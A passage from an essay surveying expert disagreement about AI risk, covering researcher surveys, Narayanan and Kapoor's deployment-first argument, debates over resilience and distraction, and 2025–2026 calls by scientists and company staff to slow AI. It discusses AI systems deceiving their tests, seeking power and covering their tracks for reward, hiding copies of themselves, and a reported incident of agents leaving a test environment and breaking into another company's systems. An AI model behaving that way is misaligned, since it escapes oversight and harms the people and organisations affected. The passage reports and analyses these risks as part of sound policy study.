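Scientists were nearly five times as likely as the public to be simply positive about AI, but twice as many scientists were ambivalent as positive. The largest group was both enthusiastic and worried, which the usual division of the field into enthusiasts and worriers leaves out. A scientist in this group would probably have told UCL that the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, but that answer would have expressed only half of their view. The 40.9% is not the share who fear extinction, because the high risks in question were risks to society in general.

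The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared the public with 1,013 people it called AI experts, also in 2025. The experts were more optimistic about AI's effects on various parts of society but, like the public, they wanted more regulation. Similarly, two-thirds of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. More than 65% also wanted some limit on the text and images that companies may use for training. These answers fit the deployment view very well, but they also fit the extinction-risk view, whose supporters have been asking for regulation and liability since at least the pause letter.

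*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives the clearest sign that individual researchers hold opinions that sound incompatible. It reports that 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. By the same arithmetic, at least 19% thought both that researchers should be concerned about these risks and that AGI is too far away to worry about.

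Some of these people may have answered carelessly, but most of them could defend their answers. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and reads interviews with people who put it at 50% will think the risk is overstated, but may also think a 5% chance deserves his colleagues' attention. Safety researchers were much less likely to call the risks overstated. They averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), while the academics and engineers averaged over 3.

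### Why a 5% risk is seldom the top worry

Grace and colleagues found that the median AI author puts the chance of something like extinction at 5%, but in another team's survey only 3.4% of AI researchers called it their main worry. The two teams surveyed different people, but that isn't the main reason for the difference, because Grace and colleagues found the same pattern among their own respondents, who ranked a catastrophe caused by badly set goals only seventh for concern.

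In 2023, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 25% or more. At UCL, at most about one reply in ten was about advanced AI and losing control of it. If the two groups had the same beliefs, and the people who named these worries were the ones who thought a catastrophe most likely, then researchers would start to call it their main worry when they put the chance at around 25%. The threshold would be higher for existential risk alone. This calculation is rough, since some people with high estimates surely named something else, but a median of 5% is compatible with a small group putting extinction first.

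If people ranked their worries by multiplying the probability of a harm by the number of lives lost, even a 1% chance of extinction would rank above deepfakes, fraud and unemployment combined. So either researchers don't rank their worries this way, or they don't really believe the 5%.

The first explanation is plausible because hardly anyone ranks worries like that. If you asked the hundreds of thousands of people who live near Vesuvius what worries them most, many would probably mention rent or their children's jobs. That wouldn't mean they think the volcano can't erupt, and they would be angry if the government stopped monitoring it. Similarly, 70% of Grace and colleagues' respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on AI's risks, although few people at UCL named the most extreme of those risks.

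There is also some support for the second explanation. Answers to Grace and colleagues' extinction questions were inconsistent across wordings, which wouldn't happen if respondents had firm beliefs. For some respondents, "5%" may be a polite way to say that they can't rule extinction out, and a risk they merely can't rule out could easily fail to come to mind when they saw an empty answer box.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further than either explanation supports when they recommend that policymakers and researchers work on the harms that already concern people "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their survey is a good reason to work on those harms and good evidence against the claim that the field is preoccupied with extinction. But they asked people what worried them, and to justify setting aside future risks they would need evidence about what people should do. Most researchers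 can worry about present harms while a few study extinction risk.

A pollster could separate the two explanations by asking each researcher what probability they give an AI catastrophe, how they would divide $100 million between preventing one and making today's systems more reliable, and why. Someone who says 5% and allocates nothing to prevention may reasonably think that nobody knows how to prevent a catastrophe, or may admit that the 5% was a guess.

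## 2025 to 2026: the argument for putting deployment first

A survey of worries can't show that present harms should come first. That takes an argument, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the fullest one. They began with *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, and have added to it since. They say the essay states a worldview and doesn't defend a proposition, so readers have to assemble the argument themselves. With one step that other critics supply, it goes roughly like this:

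1. AI changes society only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, which is slowly.
2. AI does harm mainly where people use it, and they can prevent or limit the harm there.
3. Catastrophe scenarios, and the probabilities people attach to them, are too uncertain to steer policy.
4. Good practices and resilient institutions built for today's AI will also work for stronger AI.
5. Talk of extinction draws attention and money away from present harms.

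The conclusion is that the urgent task is good practice in deploying AI of any kind. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for the first four steps. The fifth, that talk of extinction is a distraction, comes mostly from others, such as *Nature*'s editors. The conclusion doesn't depend on it, because if the first four steps are true, deployment should come first even if the fifth is false.

The word "normal" has annoyed people on both sides. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the argument's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. Watters (2026) also rejected the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education. Narayanan and Kapoor have since written that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

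### How quickly AI spreads

Before a new AI method changes much, companies have to turn it into products, people have to decide to use them, and firms, laws and habits have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor think the later stages take decades, however fast the methods improve. Their main precedent is electricity, which hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained much from it only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

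Where mistakes can do serious harm, the need for safety slows deployment further. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors already suspected.

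Figures for access to AI are also a poor measure of how much people use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If 40% of workers accounted for all those hours, the average user would have spent between half an hour and three and a half hours of a 40-hour week on it. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor added in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them there.

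They also report later evidence that complicates this example. When OpenAI released GPT-5, the software began to choose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Evidently some barriers to adoption disappear when people don't have to change their habits. People who expect rapid change make a more general version of this argument, which Sarma and colleagues summarise. A very capable system might adapt itself to a company, fix its own early problems and learn on the job, and competition would push firms to let it. On this view, electricity is a poor comparison, because it couldn't install itself. The lack of a large economic effect so far is consistent with slow integration, but also with the early part of a "J-curve", in which a new technology brings little measurable benefit for some years and a lot later.

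AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, make this objection more pressing. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the announcement, partly because Google hadn't released the code or the thousands of lines of instructions. But they accepted that there was "mounting evidence" that agents could do certain kinds of work almost unaided for very long periods.

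Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles are outside the AI. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, and not for lack of clever designs. So they don't expect even recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026) made this concession more prominently in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote at the ICML conference in Seoul that summer. He defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.

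They also say that no new breakthrough in AI's abilities should make anyone doubt their view. This is consistent, because a better model doesn't reorganise a hospital or a law firm by itself, but it means their view has to be tested in other ways. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

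The bigger problem is that slow adoption is reassuring about only some dangers. It is a good reason to expect that most people will keep their jobs for a while, and it gives hospitals time to notice mistakes. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. A reckless company doesn't have to wait for other companies either. If 1,000 companies could put an AI agent in charge of something dangerous and 990 of them took 20 years to do it, the other ten might still cause serious harm by doing it sooner.

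The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted that AI was affecting the economy slowly, like earlier general-purpose technologies, but not that its dangers were normal, since they can surprise even the people who build it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a reader can accept one half of their case without the other, and they base their argument for safety on other grounds.

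### Where the harm happens

One of these grounds is that a model has little information about what people do with its output. Suppose a criminal wants to trick an employee of a large company into giving up a password. He uses an AI model to collect public information about her and write her a friendly email. Neither request is sinister by itself, and the model can't distinguish the fraudulent email from a marketing one. If its developers train it to refuse such requests, they will mostly inconvenience marketers. Email filters, browsers that block malicious websites and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the email, and security engineers have been improving them for decades.

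Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons. AI may help someone find information, but they still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and keep track of dangerous materials. These measures also help against terrorists who don't use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation, liability and the market to make most companies careful. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, known for its caution, leads the industry, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But these are only a few companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give a counterexample. Social media companies have arguably paid too little attention to the safety of their recommendation algorithms, and neither the market nor regulators have corrected them. It is clear whose car hit someone,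 but researchers still disagree about what news feeds do to people. So the incentives work best for harm that is easy to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, which is a large gap in an argument about catastrophe.

Another gap concerns models that companies use internally before release. A developer might let its newest model write code, run experiments and manage servers for months before any customer sees it. No hospital or medical regulator would check the results, and the company responsible for catching mistakes would also be in a hurry. If the model escaped and did damage, the people running the downstream defences might not know it existed.

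Laws that require companies to report incidents only partly solve this. After a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* concluded that American state laws might be ill-equipped for such events and that the European duty to report them also has important limitations.

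Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a company that uses a model internally is also deploying it. Their recommended practices would then apply, such as giving the model only the access each task needs, recording what it does, and having it stop automatically when it crosses a limit. They also warn against "AI organizations", large systems of agents that a developer runs in parallel with ordinary institutions. I think this answer works, but it stretches the word "deployment". If the word covers a model's first day inside the laboratory, then putting deployment first includes much of what people with the extinction-risk view have been asking for.

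A more optimistic argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to kill them and turn it off. (He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.) Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out this argument and two others step by step, because sceptics had mostly made them in interviews and opinion pieces. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the other side, but the reconstructions are fair. This one goes roughly as follows:

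1. A superintelligent AI can threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. People have to build it, let it control the resources it runs on, automate the economy, give it access to weapons, and fail to shut it down.
2. At each checkpoint, people can intervene.
3. So people can prevent the catastrophe.

The conclusion is about what people *can* do, so it is reassuring only if they will also recognise a checkpoint when they reach it and agree to act in time. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people will, because new models have surprised their own developers and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023.

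They also think that checkpoints that come after the AI is built are close to useless, since a superintelligence could earn money, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself. This is a good reply to people who accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible. It is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that people equipped with AI would never face anything so far beyond their own abilities.

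### What to do with an unknown probability

*At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their most important essays, includes one from July 2024 that calls probability estimates of AI catastrophe "too unreliable to inform policy". Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and poker players can calculate their odds because they know what is in the deck, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model.

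They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements resolved the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is a different kind of estimate, because no measurement can settle it in advance.

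One objection is that nobody can correct a policy after an extinction. As Price argued against *Nature*'s editors, a very bad outcome deserves attention even at a low probability. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy compare waiting for certainty to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. The asteroid also seems an odd example for setting a risk aside, since a 2% risk was enough to keep astronomers measuring.

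But uncertainty about the size of the risk can matter less than uncertainty about whether a policy would reduce it. Suppose a research programme would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by a tenth. If the probability is 0.1%, the programme saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If it is 10%, the programme saves 80 million. At a cost of a billion dollars, it is a bargain either way, so nobody needs to know which probability is right. Now suppose a law restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might cut the probability by a tenth or might raise it by a tenth. A better estimate of the probability won't help, because the doubt is about whether the law does good or harm.

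Narayanan and Kapoor have the second kind of doubt. They think that restricting powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation after the treaties on nuclear weapons, could make a catastrophe more likely. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, they would share those models' flaws. Only researchers at the few companies with those models would have the deep access that safety research needs. The restrictions would also give great power to whoever enforced them.

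So their argument doesn't justify ignoring the risk, and they don't use it that way. In the 2026 Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that existential threats are among the "valid things to worry about" and that he is glad people research them. Nor is it an argument against all regulation. Jotwell points out that it doesn't extend to laws against harms such as deepfakes or lost jobs from today's systems and their near successors.

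Kapoor and Narayanan also object on political grounds that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. In their May 2026 essay, they say a measure needs stronger justification the more it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They recall that the American government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later gave up, and online banking now depends on encryption. However, people can also reasonably reject being exposed to a risk of extinction that they never agreed to, so the principle doesn't clearly favour leaving AI companies alone.

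*Radical Optionality* takes a position in between. It assumes that there is a real possibility of AI as important as the Industrial Revolution arriving within ten years, and that its capabilities are deeply uncertain. It therefore argues that governments should build the capacity to govern AI before they know which measures they will need. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly advise policymakers to be ready to change course. Hiring more government engineers is one step that people could support even if they completely disagree about how likely such AI is.

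### Whether today's safeguards will work on stronger AI

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, and they sort resilience measures into four groups. The table shows how well they think each group would work if they are wrong about superintelligence.

| Aim | Examples | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society in general | Protect the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
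| Build the ability to respond | Research on risks, technical experts in government, transparency from developers | Still useful |
| Defend against AI's harms | Early warnings, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
| Spread AI and control over it widely | Openly released models, competition, several regulators | Might make AI harder to control |

So even by Narayanan and Kapoor's account, part of the programme doesn't carry over to the other view. Open models let more people build defences, but nobody can withdraw a released model that turns out to be dangerous. They recommend going ahead with the fourth group "cautiously", and say that compromise between the two views won't remove this conflict.

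Computer security is their best evidence for the rest of the argument. For years, attackers and defenders have both had freely available tools that search software for flaws at a scale no person could match. Defenders used them to find and repair flaws first, and could look more deeply into their own systems. There was a period when 15-year-olds could take major shopping sites and search engines offline, but society survived the transition without restricting who could own a computer.

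People who put deployment first also rely on having several defences at once. Suppose an attack on a bank has to get past an email filter, the staff, a fraud check, a limit on transfers and an auditor. If each stops nine attempts out of ten, and their failures are unrelated, one attempt in 100,000 gets through all five. But if the attacker understands all five defences and finds a trick that works on every one, the failures coincide, and in the worst case one attempt in ten succeeds. People who hold the extinction-risk view think a very capable AI would be that sort of attacker.

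Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders will have AI too, and can inspect the internals of a system they suspect. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but hope to stop capability from turning into power by limiting what AI systems can access and decide. People on the other side doubt this will work and try to make sure that a powerful AI would have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply depends on defenders being able to trust their own AI, which they may not be able to do if it shares the faults of the AI they are defending against.

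The hardest question is whether people will find out early that a system is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it, so it will never get to run a factory. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, likewise expects AI systems to have small failures before fatal ones. People would learn from the small failures, as they did when they noticed that some systems were unfair. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that nobody knows how a future system will fail.

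A more specific answer is that the robot fails early because it is stupid. A system that understood its tests well enough to behave during them would pass and go on to the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, and call deception an engineering problem that developers should work on before and after release. But engineers usually learn from failures they can see, and they wouldn't see a successful deception. Swoboda and colleagues add that if superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

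Some sceptics think that fixing ordinary human failings would be enough. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty, and in simplified form it goes:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if people are careless, ignorant, malicious or otherwise fallible.
2. So people can reduce the risk by reducing these failings.
3. They have plenty of other reasons to do that.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

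The last step works only if people can find and fix the relevant failings without studying those scenarios. Suppose the failing that matters is that engineers trust a test that a strong model can recognize as a test. Fixing it requires studying models that can do this, which is one of the scenarios the argument was meant to make unnecessary to study. Swoboda and colleagues also note that the first step risks being empty. If handing research over to AI too readily counts as human frailty, then probably every technological disaster does, and the argument gives no guidance on what to do.

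Resilience has a more practical problem, which follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's own point about slow adoption. It depends on persuading hospitals, schools, power companies and small public offices to change how they work. If organisations take decades to make good use of AI, harm will be slower to arrive, but many of them will also be slow to defend themselves with it. A criminal with a new AI tool can exploit a flaw in hospital software within a week, and the hospital may take six months to install the fix.

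Kapoor and Narayanan grant much of this. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and describe the American government's efforts on resilience as underwhelming. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such efforts worldwide "uneven and largely untested", with procedures for responding to cyberattacks fairly mature and tools for detecting AI-made content still at an early stage. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restriction would still do worse. Openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so restriction would delay things by a few months at most, and it would fail if somebody found a much cheaper way to train a powerful model.

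You can accept this argument without thinking that catastrophe is speculative. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees that widely available AI could help someone kill thousands or millions of people, but she expects strict limits on access to be ineffective and bad for freedom. She also prefers resilience.

In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a non-profit organisation to work on these problems. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and say it must become central, with alignment as one part of a broad portfolio. They also list the prospects of recursive self-improvement, which the 2025 essay had covered in a few sentences, among the subjects that need evidence.

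### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The distraction argument is the third that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct. Critics say that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies direct public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

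Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that warnings about extinction have any of these effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the warnings. In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Even if all four effects were real, the argument would still need the premise that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms rather than to unrelated topics.

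Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this premise on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024, the first with 3,000 participants in the United States, the second with 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third with 4,800 in the United States. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

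Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms. The last column gives the p-value adjusted for the number of tests, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

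| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these changes is negative, whereas most would be if distraction worked as critics say. That one just misses the threshold and didn't recur in June. In all groups, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the idea that each reader has a fixed amount of worry.

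These results are much weaker evidence about governments and funders. Participants could raise both ratings without trading one off against the other. A regulator with 20 inspectors who assigns five of them to frontier models has only 15 left to check hiring software, even if she is as worried about hiring software as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same reservation, that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI policies in their second experiment, but the article itself doesn't give the results. Newsom's decisions are more direct evidence about government, though they concern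 one governor in one year.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups, report that warnings of extinction haven't kept the public mobilised for long, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

Even proof that talk of extinction distracts from deployment problems wouldn't show which should come first. A fire alarm distracts people from their work, and whether that is bad depends on whether there is a fire. The complaint is persuasive only to someone who already thinks the danger of extinction is small, distant or impossible to reduce.

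### Many smaller harms that add up

Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's definitions of two kinds of existential catastrophe that AI could cause. A "decisive" catastrophe is an open takeover, for instance by a superintelligence that nobody can control. An "accumulative" one builds up gradually, as AI creates severe vulnerabilities and erodes the political and economic structures that society depends on.

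Suppose fakes, fraud and lost jobs weaken a country's institutions by 3% a year, and reforms repair 2%. After 50 years of losing a net 1%, the institutions have about 60% of their original strength, and a pandemic or war they would once have survived may bring them down. If reforms repair the full 3%, the damage doesn't accumulate. Nobody can measure institutions this precisely, but the example shows that the position depends on AI doing damage faster than societies repair it. The history of industrial technology gives some reason to doubt that, since many countries did eventually deal with dangerous factories and unsafe food.

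*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) explores a similar possibility. It focuses on how AI systems that already exist, or soon will, might worsen existential risks from sources that people had already identified. It deliberately doesn't estimate AI's net effect on those risks.

Kasirzadeh's position falls between the two views, sharing its outcome with one and its causes with the other. Narayanan and Kapoor say the change of focus they want roughly matches her distinction, but her account still relies largely on attackers such as cybercriminals, while they worry about ordinary profit-seeking by businesses. They also think the result, though extremely serious, is unlikely to be existential.

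Someone who accepts accumulative risk would support nearly all the practices of responsible deployment, and would also want someone to add up the harm across different systems. Utah's regulators can check whether one company's software prescribes acne cream safely, and a bank's regulators can check its lending software. Each may find the harm small enough to accept, but perhaps nobody is checking the total.

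This person would also be hard to classify in a survey. If she named misinformation as her greatest worry, it would be because she thinks it does the most to weaken institutions, so she would be describing both a present harm and her fear of existential catastrophe.

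## 2025 to 2026: calls to stop or slow, from scientists and company staff

The scientists and company employees who called for a ban or a slowdown in 2025 and 2026 mostly feared a much faster catastrophe than an accumulative one, which would give people decades to notice what was going wrong. They usually attributed this speed to recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded could prove their own view wrong.

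### From thought experiment to company plan

For about sixty years Good's intelligence explosion was a theoretical argument, but by 2026 companies were using AI for much of their own research. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research in June arguing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code added to its software. In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

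Paul Christiano co-invented a training technique that made ChatGPT possible, and later led safety work at the American government's main AI agency. On 9 September 2026 he announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and set out why he was worried. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers. This could take anywhere from several months to several years.
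2. Better training methods would then produce more and better automated researchers, who would find still better methods.
3. This loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and limited computing power. If so, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade, and the result would be superintelligence.
4. Companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. An agent might therefore seek power and cover its tracks if that raised its score.
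5. Without much better alignment, people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence, and most of them could die.

Chalmers's doubt about shrinking improvements applies to the third step, where Christiano admits that the evidence is very uncertain. The fourth step is the problem illustrated by Wiener's war-game machine, which wins on points by destroying the country. If all five steps hold, people lose the time to find and fix mistakes, which the deployment view relies on most.

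### Twenty-five interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

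The 80% figure describes the study's participants, not AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through related workshops, and ten through recommendations and contacts, including some from a training programme for alignment researchers. They tried to include contrarians, but most people found this way had already thought about self-improvement. Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, also runs a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to society, and said in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* that "we need to stop AI now". Field developed the themes alone and used Claude to sort participants' positions.

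In 18 of the interviews, the participant thought automated research would amplify every other risk from AI, because criminals and careless companies could do more with it, sooner. In 17, the participant worried that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

Sixteen interviews included technical reasons for scepticism about explosive growth, so at least 11 people must have both expressed such scepticism and ranked automated research among the worst risks. Eleven interviews mentioned limits on computing power. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. If deciding takes a tenth of a team's time and AI does everything else instantly, research goes only ten times faster, because people still have to do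 the deciding. If deciding takes half of their time, research only doubles in speed.

Academics doubted explosive growth more than company staff did. Staff mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it needed conceptual breakthroughs. A former company scientist attributed the difference to staff having watched progress from the inside and remembering how the objections of two years earlier had failed. One academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", much the same word McDermott had used in 1976. Company staff said their leaders encouraged these discussions.

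Academics and company staff both have reasons to be biased, since reviewers reward academics for criticism and investors reward companies for promises. Strong believers in AGI also tend to leave universities for the companies, which widens the gap between the groups without anyone changing their mind. Events since the interviews support the staff's view of the early stages, in which AI writes code and speeds up the people directing it, but the two groups disagreed more about the later stages.

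Field and colleagues also asked whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models to themselves and four expected public release. (The abstract gives a higher figure for internal use, 17 of 25, without explaining the difference.) One participant reasoned that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1,000,000 in salaries, more than customers would pay for it. If he is right, hospitals, regulators and the public will never see the most dangerous systems.

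### A ban until scientists agree

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably. They included Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, but also Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

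Like the pause letter, this demand left existing products alone, but it had no time limit. A researcher who thinks superintelligence is a century away could sign it without giving anything up, so the signatures are weak evidence of how soon the signers expected danger. But the demand was much stronger than the pause letter's. Scientists were far from a consensus on safety, since 58% of the AI authors whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

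A ban also has to stop companies some way before superintelligence, because on Christiano's reasoning the last stage might take only months. The signers didn't say at what point. Field and colleagues' participants had discussed this difficulty a few weeks earlier and split over "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it has to do with the danger. If the threshold is a score on a coding test, a company can stay below it and still automate its research. Almost all participants preferred making companies disclose more.

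US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in 2026 that would ban superintelligence until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Asking for brakes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control AI systems.

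The signers asked the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They asked for a way to slow this research, but signing did not mean asking for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

The website lists 1,171 signers, though Nolan counted more than 1,200 the day after publication. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, and Laura Weidinger, also of Google, signed too. Weidinger compared AI with electricity, the precedent Narayanan and Kapoor favour most, and concluded that something so transformational needs assurances on governance, safety and the public interest.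 Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that people had to slow down to survive. The signers' joint text doesn't contain the word "extinction", so Weidinger and Gao could both support it without agreeing about that risk.

The statement is far better evidence of what company staff think than anything from 2023, when a few executives and researchers spoke for each company. However, nobody knows how many of the signers' colleagues declined to sign.

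### The warnings of September 2026

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

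In his most quoted claim, Coxon wrote that other people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. He gave no probability. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he thought many OpenAI staff hadn't grasped what was at stake. He thought staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that if they didn't build superintelligence first, somebody less careful would. The article also reports that he was optimistic about agreements between American companies, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

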